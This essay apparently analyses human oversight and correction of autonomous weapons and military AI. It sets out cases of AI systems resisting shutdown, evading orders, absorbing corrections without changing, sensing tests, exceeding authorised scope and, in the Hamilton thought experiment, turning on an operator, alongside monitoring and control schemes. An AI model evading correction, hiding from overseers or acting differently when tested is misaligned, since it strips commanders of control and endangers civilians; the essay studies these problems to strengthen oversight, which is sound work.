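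Suppose that a machine labels half the objects it detects as targets, and that the operator goes along with its label 999 times in 1,000, whichever label it is. The weapon then attacks half the objects, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. For someone who knows the label, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.999 log₂ 0.999 − 0.001 log₂ 0.001 ≈ 0.011 bits

The operator's share is therefore about 1 per cent. She may approve every attack and count as in the loop under any official definition, yet someone who knew only the machine's labels could predict almost everything that happens.

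| How often the operator agrees | Her share in the outcome |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

The measure doesn't capture whether the operator's decisions are right. In the top row, an operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin gets a share of 100 per cent. Suppose the machine in the example is wrong once in 1,000 times. An excellent operator who catches every error, and never overrules the machine otherwise, agrees with it 99.9 per cent of the time and gets a share of 1 per cent. A careless operator who never looks at the target but presses the wrong button once in 1,000 times also gets 1 per cent. Over 10,000 objects, the excellent operator prevents about ten mistakes, while the careless one adds about ten.

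Douer and Meyer measure the operator's influence, which they call causal responsibility, not the quality of her judgement or her moral blame. They acknowledge that their model assumes the system and its surroundings behave in a stable pattern and the operator knows how accurate the machine is. They also acknowledge that the model ignores time and that their weapon example leaves out stress, workload and training. The model treats approval and veto alike, since the operator decides in both cases and the only difference is whether she has to act or can stay passive. But that difference determines what happens when she is too slow, as the time budget shows.

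Douer and Meyer conclude that the human share of responsibility is often low even when people have major functions, and that general policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading. This quantifies the worry about responsibility gaps and is a strong argument against blaming the operator for whatever the weapon does. It is a weaker argument against having a human trigger corrections. Corrections are rare when the machine works well, so even an operator who makes all of them correctly will have a small share. A low score is a reason to investigate whether the operator catches the errors, which the formula cannot determine.

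### When a human trigger works

Whether operators have enough time depends partly on the system's design. In the valley, a dive lasts about 10 seconds, so an operator who needs 20 could not stop it even with an abort button. But a monitor could block further attacks until she has seen the result of the first, which would give her time to hold back the others. Longer detection ranges and slower weapons also give operators more time. Where none of this is possible, as in the last second before an F-16 hits the ground, only an automatic correction will be fast enough.

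How many systems an operator can supervise depends on how many decisions they require at once. One person can supervise twelve munitions that circle for an hour and attack one by one, but may fail with three that dive at the same time. A planner should therefore consider the number of decisions in the busiest minute of the mission rather than the average. The planner must also choose in advance whether a weapon holds its fire or continues without the operator when there are more decisions than she can handle.

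*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) applies the philosopher Robert Nozick's test for knowledge to soldiers identifying civilians. Under this test, a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. The Patriot crew fails through no fault of its own, because the screen showed the same symbol for a Tornado as for a missile. An operator in the valley who has only the classifier's label also fails, but she passes if sharp video or a scout on the ground reveals the tractor. A second source of this kind helps the operator more than a better explanation of the classifier's output.

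Training can make up for some weaknesses in the other conditions, but not all. Hawley wants crews to use difficult cases to learn when to trust the system and when to examine it more closely, and to stay in the job long enough to become expert. That might have saved the Tornado, since a crew that had practised with false alarms could have spent its minute waiting. It would not help an operator who has only two seconds to respond or no link to the system.

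Sources disagree about how much an army can improve oversight of a weapon after buying it. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed when a system enters service, and it recommends certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. The argument holds for sensors, displays and the weapon's speed, which are expensive to change later, but less so for training and for what the system does by default when nobody responds. The Air Force changed the rules for Patriot during a war, although the change went too far.

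An armed force can test whether its operators can correct a weapon's errors by inserting false tracks among the real ones in exercises, without warning and at the pace of an actual attack. If crews stop forty-five of fifty false tracks, human correction works under those conditions, but if they stop only five, the weapon is automatic in practice, even if it is not classified as automatic. According to Hawley, the Army assumed that Patriot operators would make up for the system's known classification errors and never tested whether they could.

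## Will a system detect its own errors and accept correction?

When an operator is too slow or sees too little to correct a weapon, correction can be left to the weapon only if it can detect its own errors. The weapon must also stop when ordered to, in case a person notices an error first.

Military writers have begun to draw on research on the control problem to discuss whether a system will detect its own errors and accept correction, though the fields still use different terms. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, from the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, observes that AI researchers talk about alignment, which means getting a system to pursue its users' intended aims, while diplomats talk about norms.

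### Detecting an error from the inside

A munition can easily detect a failing battery or a lost radio link, because its designers know what normal readings look like. Detecting that it has misidentified a target is much harder. To detect that it is attacking a tractor, for example, the munition would have to recognise the tractor, and it probably would not have attacked if it could do that.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions. Their confidence can stay high even when they are wrong, as in Devitt's example of the truck in fog. Software that checks a classifier by adding up its confidence figures would estimate five mistakes in 100 labels at 95 per cent, even if all 100 objects were misclassified tractors. A check after the attack is no more reliable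 if it uses the same classifier, a weakness shared by Arkin and Ulam's adaptor.

A system can also have learned the wrong task. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI alignment in national security, describes a program that engineers trained to reach a coin in obstacle courses. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so the program learned to go right. When the engineers put the coin elsewhere, the program still ran to the right-hand edge instead of to the coin. If it had checked its performance against what it had learned, it would have found no error.

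A system with this kind of fault can pass every test in which the right aim and the wrong one lead to the same behaviour. The fault may also get worse as the system improves. If a classifier has learned to label anything with a cab and a long flat load as a launcher, a better camera will lead it to misidentify more tractors with trailers.

People can be fooled too. In another experiment CNAS describes, engineers used human feedback to train a robotic arm to grasp objects. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp to the people watching. An operator who judges a munition only by its own video could make the same mistake.

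As with a run-time monitor, the remedy is independent evidence. Harvard's Belfer Center describes automated warning systems that look for passing civilians and for the symbols on humanitarian sites, and can pause an attack when they find a risk. Such a system is more likely to catch an error than a classifier that checks itself, because it looks for people instead of rechecking whether the target is a launcher. It could still miss a farmer inside the cab of a vehicle mistaken for a launcher, and it will sometimes detect civilians who are not there.

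### Ten mistaken stops for each correct one

As with Patriot and friendly aircraft, a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Take a very good detector that catches every faulty engagement and wrongly stops only 1 per cent of the sound ones. If 1 engagement in 1,000 is faulty, the detector makes one correct stop and

999 × 0.01 ≈ 10

mistaken ones. About 10 of every 11 stops are therefore mistaken, even though the detector is right about 99 per cent of engagements. The proportion depends heavily on how common faults are.

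| Faulty engagements per 1,000 | Correct stops | Mistaken stops | Share of stops that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 500 | 500 | 5 | 1% |

Snow in the valley could move the munitions from the top row to the bottom one within an hour. The detector's alarms would then deserve much more trust, unless the snow also made the detector less accurate. The brigade would not know at first which row applied, but the number of stops would be a clue. In the top row, about one dive in ninety ends in a stop. If three of the first four dives end in a stop, the commander has good reason to ground the remaining munitions without waiting for an explanation.

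Whether ten mistaken stops are too many depends on how much harm each one does. Giving up ten attacks on launchers to spare one farmer is worth it if a mistaken attack is more than ten times as bad as a missed launcher, but accepting ten mistaken stops from a battery that protects a town could be disastrous.

With the same figures, self-modification would turn out much worse. If the munition retrained its classifier whenever the detector reported an error, and 1 engagement in 1,000 was faulty, ten of every eleven training examples would be real launchers that the detector had wrongly rejected. The munition would gradually learn not to attack launchers.

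Sending each alarm to a person for confirmation helps only if that person keeps checking them. After ten false alarms, she may dismiss the eleventh without checking it, for the same reasons that operators miss errors in other reliable systems. Designers could instead require two detectors to agree before stopping an engagement. If each detector wrongly stops 1 per cent of sound engagements and their errors are unrelated, together they will stop only 1 sound engagement in 10,000, and about ten of every eleven stops will be correct. The second detector adds nothing, however, if the same snow misleads both.

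### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

The standard account of what it means for a system to accept correction comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. At a minimum, it must:

- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
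- not manipulate or deceive them;
- repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least report the damage;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

An ordinary abort button addresses only the first requirement. A munition that meets the third would also report that ice was blocking its receiver, and under the fourth, a munition that retrained itself would have to keep responding to the abort signal. Nayebi (2026) points out that one attraction of the idea is that designers do not have to specify all of human value. They could make a weapon correctable without first defining what makes every possible attack lawful.

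A machine can resist correction without fearing death. If it chooses the action with the highest expected score, and it scores nothing after a shutdown, avoiding shutdown raises its score. Designers could award points for shutting down on command, but Soares and colleagues show that the right number of points is hard to set.

Suppose that a munition earns 10 points for completing its search and *c* points for shutting down when told to, and that there is a 30 per cent chance of such an order. Staying in contact is worth

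0.7 × 10 + 0.3*c* = 7 + 0.3*c*

The munition could also fly behind a ridge where no order can reach it. If this costs 1 point, hiding is worth 9, so the munition hides whenever *c* is below about 6.7. Raising *c* creates the opposite problem. If the munition can alarm its operator by flying towards friendly troops, and this costs 1 point but raises the chance of a shutdown order to 80 per cent, the manoeuvre is worth

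0.2 × 9 + 0.8*c* = 1.8 + 0.8*c*

This exceeds the value of normal flight when *c* is above 10.4, so the munition would threaten its own side to make the operator press the button.

Setting *c* at 10, the same as the reward for completing the search, removes both incentives because the munition then earns the same reward whether or not the order comes. But it gains nothing by repairing a broken receiver, so it would fail the third requirement whenever the repair reduced its reward at all. Soares and colleagues found that no proposal had been shown to meet all their requirements, and they left the problem "wide-open".

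They also limit the problem to systems with enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the shutdown button or manipulating the people near it. Programmers can easily make a simple system shut down at the press of a button. A classifier that labels images, for example, can't do any of these things to prevent it. If one of the munitions over the valley ignores an abort order, engineers should look for a jammed link, a slow processor or a programming mistake before they suspect that it resisted deliberately.

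A system that accepted correction from anyone would also be faulty. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible system, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. A submissive munition would obey an abort order from the enemy. Encrypting commands can keep outsiders from issuing them, but it cannot resolve a conflict between a commander who orders an attack and an operator who wants to stop it, so someone has to decide beforehand whose order prevails.

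### The off-switch game

One response is to make the system uncertain about its aim, which gives it a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but does not know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person; propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off.

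Suppose that an attack is worth +10 if the target is a launcher and −20 if it is a tractor, and that the munition puts the chance of a launcher at 0.8. Attacking at once is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

Switching itself off is worth 0. If the munition waits, and the operator makes the wrong decision with probability *e* whichever object is there, the result is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.2 × (−20) × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

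With a perfect operator, waiting is worth 8, because she allows every good attack and blocks every bad one. With an operator whose error rate is *e*, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*, while attacking at once is worth 4. A system that maximises this value therefore defers only when the operator's error rate is below one third.

A more confident munition demands a better operator.

| Munition's confidence that the target is a launcher | Value of attacking at once | Value of waiting | Highest error rate at which it still waits |
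|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 − 12*e* | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 10% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |

The West Point cadets in Kahn and colleagues' experiment misidentified 23 per cent of the aircraft in their practice rounds. A munition with 80 per cent confidence would wait for operators with that error rate, but one with 95 per cent confidence would attack without them. The table uses the munition's own confidence, which may be wrong. A classifier that confidently mistakes tractors for launchers is therefore bad at detecting its error and unlikely to wait for someone who might catch it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude more generally that a system overconfident in its judgements will be difficult to correct.

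A system can be right to ignore a poor supervisor. For example, an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone has a clear task, and the toddler cannot judge its driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. But armies would not want to apply this reasoning to their soldiers, because an operator who hesitates over a blurred picture may often be wrong and still have the legal authority to stop the attack.

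The game also assumes that waiting carries no penalty. If the launcher may drive away in the meantime and this risk lowers the payoff by 2 points, waiting is worth 6 − 12*e*, and the munition defers only to operators who err less than one time in six. If delay lowers the payoff by 4 points, the munition gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect operator. A designer therefore cannot rely on the incentive to defer during a dive, when time is shortest and a mistake is about to become irreversible.

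*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a system can also lose its incentive to follow shutdown commands if programmers misspecify the value of outcomes. In the example above, if someone enters the value of hitting a tractor as +5 instead of −20, the munition calculates that attacking at once is worth 9 and waiting for a perfect operator is worth only 8, because she will correctly block attacks on tractors and it counts those blocked attacks as losses.

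Designers could make the system less sure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that adding more uncertainty than the evidence justifies makes a system less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. For the munition, it is simpler for an armed force to keep the abort decision out of its calculations. If the operator's signal cuts the power to the fuse directly, the abort does not depend on how reliable the munition estimates her to be. The off-switch game is more relevant to a system that controls enough of its own equipment to work around such a switch.

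### Is resistance likely?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that a sufficiently advanced artificial general intelligence, unlike a traditional weapon with a kill switch, might treat any control mechanism as an obstacle to its objectives and get around it.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) doubts that the usual arguments prove so much, because they often leave out the effect of the shutdown request itself. His dog wants to eat something disgusting from the pavement but drops it when told to. Similarly, a system may prefer to continue its task until somebody objects, and then prefer to stop. A shutdown order is also evidence that continuing could have very bad results, as it is in the off-switch game.

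This is a good reply to anyone who infers that a machine will resist correction just because it has a goal. But it applies only if engineers have built the machine to give weight to what people want or to learn from their orders. If a munition's score depends only on destroyed launchers, an abort order gives it no information that would change what it does.

Thorstad is also arguing about catastrophes that could end humanity's prospects. He accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some tests, but objects that a few limited experiments cannot show that future systems would resist even when doing so would cause such a catastrophe. A weapon can do serious harm on a much smaller scale. A munition that responds to an abort order ten seconds late may kill a farmer, so armies have reason to test for resistance even if Thorstad is right.

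He also warns that methods for preventing resistance can make systems worse at their work. One method trains a system to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that it does not try to prolong its own operation. A munition trained this way might be as likely to end its search after ten minutes as after an hour, even if launchers usually appear late. That could be acceptable for a cheap munition but not for a battery that a town depends on.

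### The drone that turned on its operator

The most famous military example of a machine resisting correction is a simulation that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In his account, a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missiles and earned points for destroying them. A human operator gave the final permission for each strike and sometimes refused it.

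The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”* reproduces the society's account of what the colonel said next. In his scenario, the drone killed the operator "because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". Its trainers then taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

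After the story spread, Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run it and did not need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) reported that an Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) could not establish where the thought experiment came from.

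The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved. But it resembles a problem described by Soares and colleagues, who warn against adding penalties to a system that already has a reason to resist. Each penalty blocks one way of resisting, and the system then searches for another. They compare this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. In Hamilton's story, the fault is that the drone earns points for destroying missiles whether or not the operator agrees. If strikes without permission earned no points, the drone would gain nothing by killing the operator.

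The story also depends on odd design choices. The War Zone asked how a drone that needed human permission for every lethal strike could attack its operator without it, and why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could have blocked such attacks entirely, for example with a geographical limit. A run-time monitor could enforce such a limit regardless of how the drone scored points. The drone would also need information about where the operator was and what the tower did, which a program trained only to recognise missile sites would not have.

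Such stories may still affect real systems, because language models learn from vast amounts of text. CNAS cites evidence that fictional accounts of misbehaving AI can influence how models behave, and suggests that the familiar story of military AI turning on its operators may add to the risk for models that armed forces use.

### Corrections that change nothing

A system could also accept an order and carry on much as before. Sahoo (2026) calls this "correction absorption" in *The Controllability Trap*, which is about military agents built on large language models. These agents interpret orders in ordinary language, make multi-step plans and use other software as tools. An agent planning a convoy might acknowledge an order to avoid a dangerous road and then send the trucks down it at night.

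Sahoo proposes to measure the problem with a correction impact ratio:

CIR = actual change in behaviour / intended change in behaviour

If the commander wants a drone to stop watching a site altogether and the drone moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere, the ratio of actual to intended change is 0.4. Before entering service, a system would have to reach a ratio of 0.9 for large corrections, such as aborting a mission, and 0.6 for moderate ones.

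This is more useful than recording whether the system acknowledged the order. But the formula measures the size of a change and not its direction. A drone that should move 10 kilometres north but instead moves 10 kilometres south would score a perfect 1, because it has moved the intended distance. It is also unclear what to measure for many orders, and Sahoo lists the lack of a standard way to describe behaviour as an unsolved problem.

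The ratio feeds into a control quality score between 0 and 1. Five other measures do too:

- how closely the system's interpretation of an instruction matches what the operator meant;
- how far its beliefs agree with the operator's;
- how much remains of its irreversibility budget, a limit that the commander sets on actions that nobody can undo;
- how recently the operator confirmed its status;
- what share of a group of agents still responds and follows orders.

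The score equals the lowest of the six results, so one bad result lowers it even if the other five are good. Above 0.8 the mission continues normally, and from 0.6 to 0.8 the commander checks more often. Below 0.6 the agents may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4 they may only hold position and protect themselves, and below 0.2 they go into a safe state, such as returning to base or powering down. The operator also occasionally sends harmless test orders that look routine, to check whether an agent still responds.

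Sahoo illustrates the scheme with eight surveillance drones at a contested river crossing. An enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target. Three drones treat the data as genuine, and the commander tells the whole group to disregard the target. Two of the three comply, but the third shifts only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from the target. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs about the target and has it rebuild them from sources the operator has verified.

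| Minute | Event | Correction impact | Agreement of beliefs | Irreversibility budget left | Control quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mission starts | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 23 | False data arrives | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 28 | One drone partly absorbs the correction | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 33 | Commander resets the drone's beliefs | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
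| 45 | Operator confirms the drones' status | Not given | Not given | Not given | 0.86 |

Sahoo invented the scenario, and the thresholds are untested. Some of the values also do not match his explanation. He attributes the score's fall to 0.58 to the absorbed correction, but the lowest figure at that point is the agreement of beliefs. The score would have been 0.58 even if the drone had obeyed fully, unless obeying had also changed its beliefs.

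The correction impact of 0.67 is doubtful. Sahoo divides the ratio by a target before entering it in the score, and 0.4 becomes 0.67 only if the target is 0.6. His values for the start and for minute 33 fit a target of 1. With that target throughout, the score at minute 28 would be 0.4, right at the threshold of a much stricter level. The score also could not have reached its final value of 0.86 unless the commander had topped up the irreversibility budget, which the scenario does not mention. Only 0.71 of the budget was left at minute 33, it does not refill by itself, and the score cannot exceed the fraction left.

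These slips show how much a single number can depend on choices a commander would not see on the display, though they do not refute the idea of measuring control during a mission.

The scheme sensibly has software trigger the correction that is easy to apply and reverse, and leaves the one that changes how the agent judges its surroundings to a person. When the score falls, software outside the agent's own planning restricts what the agent may do, so the agent's planning cannot override the restrictions. A person decides whether to reset the agent's beliefs.

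Because the lowest measure sets the score, an enemy could trigger automatic restrictions on the whole group by spoiling just one measure. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance" and suggests hiding the thresholds and varying them at random within approved ranges. He addresses operator error less fully. The score falls whenever drone and operator disagree, whichever of them is right, and the drone must defer to an explicit override unless that would break a built-in safety rule. A rule of deference would have favoured the crew of the *Vincennes*, who rejected a correct identification.

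### From frontier models to weapons

In tests during 2026, some of the most advanced AI models did not reliably stay within the scope their users had authorised. These results are weak evidence about how the munitions over the valley would behave. The models can write code, use networks and plan around an obstacle, whereas the munition's classifier produces a label and cannot extend its own authority.

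This question matters more for software that helps people choose targets. ARI points to reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude model in the Iran war through the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's platform for analysing intelligence and supporting targeting. A model used this way cannot fire a weapon, but it could search data it isn't permitted to use, or keep recommending a type of target after an officer has told it to stop.

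Nobody yet knows how often this would happen in military use. CNAS reports that researchers have hardly studied whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave. It suggests they might, because war produces unfamiliar conditions and an enemy will try to disrupt the model. Developers have also mostly trained models to be honest and harmless, but military work may require secrecy, deception and force when someone with the right authority orders them.

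A model is harder to test than a munition because it may detect the test. In some of Anthropic's evaluations in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be under test, against less than 10 per cent for the previous version. When the company suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. A model that accepts every correction in an exercise may therefore accept fewer in an operation, which is a good reason for Sahoo's test orders to look like ordinary ones.

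CNAS recommends that agencies also test their safeguards by assuming the model is working against them. A team of people would get the same access as the model, such as the ability to read and send emails or change code, and try to cause harm without setting off an alarm. For the convoy planner, the team might try to send trucks down a forbidden road while reporting that it had obeyed the order. If the team succeeds, the army needs a check on where the trucks actually go, even if it believes the model will accept correction.

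## Who approves repairs to military software, and how fast?

Even if a system accepts every correction, someone still has to write, approve and deliver each one. If the fault is in the code, this can take days, and the system may have to keep operating in the meantime.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery assigned to protect Dhahran Air Base did not fire at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, attributes the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the battery ran.

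When Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the object will appear next and searches only that part of the sky, known as the range gate. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time since the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, so the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Binary cannot express 0.1 exactly, just as decimals cannot express one third, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut the number short, which made each converted time too small by about one part in a million.

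This should have been harmless, as the computer scientist Robert Skeel explains in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*. Tracking depends on the difference between two times, and if both are too small in the same proportion, the error almost cancels out. But programmers had modified the software to handle fast ballistic missiles. They had written a more accurate conversion, which the program needed in about half a dozen places, and had not inserted it in all of them. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one. For radar pulses *t*₁ and *t*₂ seconds after the battery started, it calculated

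*t*₂ − *t*₁(1 − 2⁻²⁰) = (*t*₂ − *t*₁) + 2⁻²⁰*t*₁

The last term is the error. An incomplete repair had turned a harmless inaccuracy into one that grew with every hour of operation.

| Hours since the last restart | Timing error | Approximate shift of the range gate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 seconds | 55 metres | The target is off centre |
| 20 | 0.07 seconds | 137 metres | The battery can no longer track the target |
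| 100 | 0.34 seconds | 687 metres | The battery searches the wrong part of the sky |

The Israeli army noticed the problem first because it had attached data recorders to its Patriots. American commanders had decided against recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Officials could have worked out that Patriot would lose its target after about 20 hours, since the shift is proportional to running time and the system loses its target at 50 per cent. They did not, and they assumed that other crews ran their batteries for shorter periods.

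The office released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later it warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not specify how long. When the Scud arrived on 25 February, the battery had been running for more than 100 hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

Turning the battery off and on again would have reset the clock and cleared the error in 60 to 90 seconds. Doing this every eight hours would have left the crew without radar for about 0.3 per cent of the time. The soldiers could have done it at any time, but nobody had told them that they needed to, so their reaction time did not matter. The Army had the new software ready five days after receiving the data, so slow approval was not the problem either. Delivery then took ten days, which GAO attributes to the difficulty of arranging wartime transport.

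An automatic restart would have needed a timer and a limit on running time. Patriot's designers had expected it to operate for only a few hours in one place. If they had built that assumption into the software, the battery could have warned its crew or restarted itself without any information about the rounding error. Before restarting, it would have had to check that no missile was approaching, because a restart would have left the base undefended for up to a minute and a half. Six batteries protected Dhahran's airfields and ports, so they might have restarted in turn.

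Repairing the code automatically would have been far harder. The battery measured time with the same clock that its software misread, so it would have needed a second clock or some other independent check to detect the error. The repair program would then have had to find each place that still used the old conversion and run the new version for more than 20 hours to show that it could still track targets.

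Even a repaired Patriot might have missed the Scud. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the Army's documents did not support the project manager's claim of a 70 per cent success rate.

### Parnas on software that cannot be repaired in battle

Patriot's programmers could at least change its software between attacks, and did so six times during the conflict. The computer scientist David Parnas had argued in 1985 that a defence against nuclear missiles would not allow such changes. He sat on a Pentagon panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, and resigned after its first meeting. He did not object to weapons work in general, and had helped write the battle software for the Navy's A-7 attack aircraft, according to The New York Times (1985).

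Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, explains that one different input can make software behave completely differently. In a bridge or an engine, a small change in load normally has a small effect, so engineers can test a few cases and calculate the rest. Software has far too many possible states for anyone to test them all, and programmers who correct one error often introduce another.

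In David Parnas's experience, military software becomes reliable only because people keep repairing it after delivery. Programmers travelled by helicopter to Navy ships, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. The software for a missile shield would have to work the first time. Its builders could not test it under realistic conditions or know in advance what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like, and the war would end before anyone could find and correct a mistake.

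One reply was that programmers could prove the software correct instead of debugging it. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a note in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, argues that no law of computer science prevents even the most complex programs from being verified. Others pointed to the space programme, where programming errors had caused far fewer failures than hardware had.

The point about verification is correct, but a proof can only show that a program meets its specification. If engineers had specified only that Patriot must track targets during a few hours of operation, a proof could have succeeded and the battery at Dhahran would still have failed. Spaceflight is also a poor comparison, because a spacecraft has no enemy trying to surprise its programmers.

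The failure at Dhahran supports Parnas's claim that software needs repair in use, and his warning that repairs cause new errors. It does not prove that a missile shield is impossible, since a shield might work well enough with some faults. But any plan that relies on repairs during a battle has to explain who or what would make them, and a machine is now the obvious candidate.

### Daily code changes on the X-62A

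The US Air Force has shown that people can change a fighter aircraft's software very quickly if another part of the aircraft guards against their mistakes. The X-62A VISTA is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to evaluate different flight controls. In a DARPA programme, AI software learned to fly it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, an average of almost 5,000 lines a flight. The flights ran from December 2022 to September 2023, and the team reprogrammed the software nearly every day during the test periods, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*.

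*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how engineers tested new software first in simulation, then on the aircraft's hardware on the ground, and only then in flight. DARPA's programme manager told Breaking Defense that the early flights had revealed no major problems but had differed somewhat from the simulations.

Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* explains that the experimental software runs alongside the original flight computer. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI at any time, though they never had to during the dogfights. The aircraft could also disconnect it automatically. The Air Current describes "safety trips" that monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears one, a trip switches off the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot.

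The safety trips work like the run-time monitors that engineers have proposed for autonomous weapons. The Air Force had proven the trips in the late 1990s and left them unchanged while the AI changed almost every day. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called this "hugely important" and said that every flight was considered low risk. A faulty change to the AI could spoil a test but was unlikely to destroy the aircraft.

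An autonomous weapon would get only part of this protection, as with Auto GCAS, because it has no pilot on board and such limits do not cover the choice of target. Targeting is becoming more relevant to the X-62A too, because it has since flown 27 autonomous intercepts using data from a live infrared sensor, according to *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* in Military & Aerospace Electronics.

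The tests also did not settle how to approve such software for ordinary service. In 2024 the school's commandant said that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine learning for flight-critical systems. The team had permission to experiment with changing software under supervision, but not to send each new version to a fleet.

In another experiment on the same aircraft, the control system received corrections during flight instead of between flights. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* presents this as a way to save time and money. This is the manufacturer's own account, but it shows that some engineers want to remove the overnight pause in which people can inspect a change.

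### Automatic patches in the AI Cyber Challenge

The case for automatic repair is strongest in cyber defence, where an attacker may use a flaw before anyone has time to correct it. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested how well software could find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on widely used open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. The teams could not touch their systems during that time.

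The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). An average task cost about $152. DARPA says the systems patched 68 per cent of the flaws they identified, but 68 per cent is the share of all 63 planted flaws that they patched. They patched 80 per cent of the 54 they found.

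They also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis by researchers with access to the competition's database, counts 25 flaws and 12 patches. The organisers reported the unplanted flaws to the programs' maintainers.

A patch had to remove the flaw without breaking anything else. The systems checked their patches by rebuilding the program and rerunning the input that had crashed it, and nearly all also ran the program's own tests. The organisers examined the patches by hand after the contest, according to *PatchIsland* (2026). Zhang and colleagues report the accuracy of five teams.

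| Team | Final place | Points for patches | Share of submitted patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 1 | 171.0 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 2 | 100.9 | 79.2% |
| Theori | 3 | 101.6 | 31.7% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 4 | 68.8 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 5 | 54.3 | 100% |

Theori earned slightly more points for patches in the contest than Trail of Bits, although more than two thirds of its patches were wrong. Most of the wrong ones came in bursts on one or two tasks. A team with half its submissions wrong lost only about 6 per cent of its score on a task, a mild penalty that suits a contest meant to encourage experiments. A warship's crew would not accept so many wrong patches, because each one would change a program the ship depends on.

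Shellphish's perfect record is encouraging, but its system filtered its patches strictly and submitted fewer correct ones than the winner. Among other checks, it ran each patched program on random inputs for five minutes to see whether it would crash again. Zhang and colleagues do not conclude that such filtering solves the problem, partly because the record also depends on which flaws the system happened to patch.

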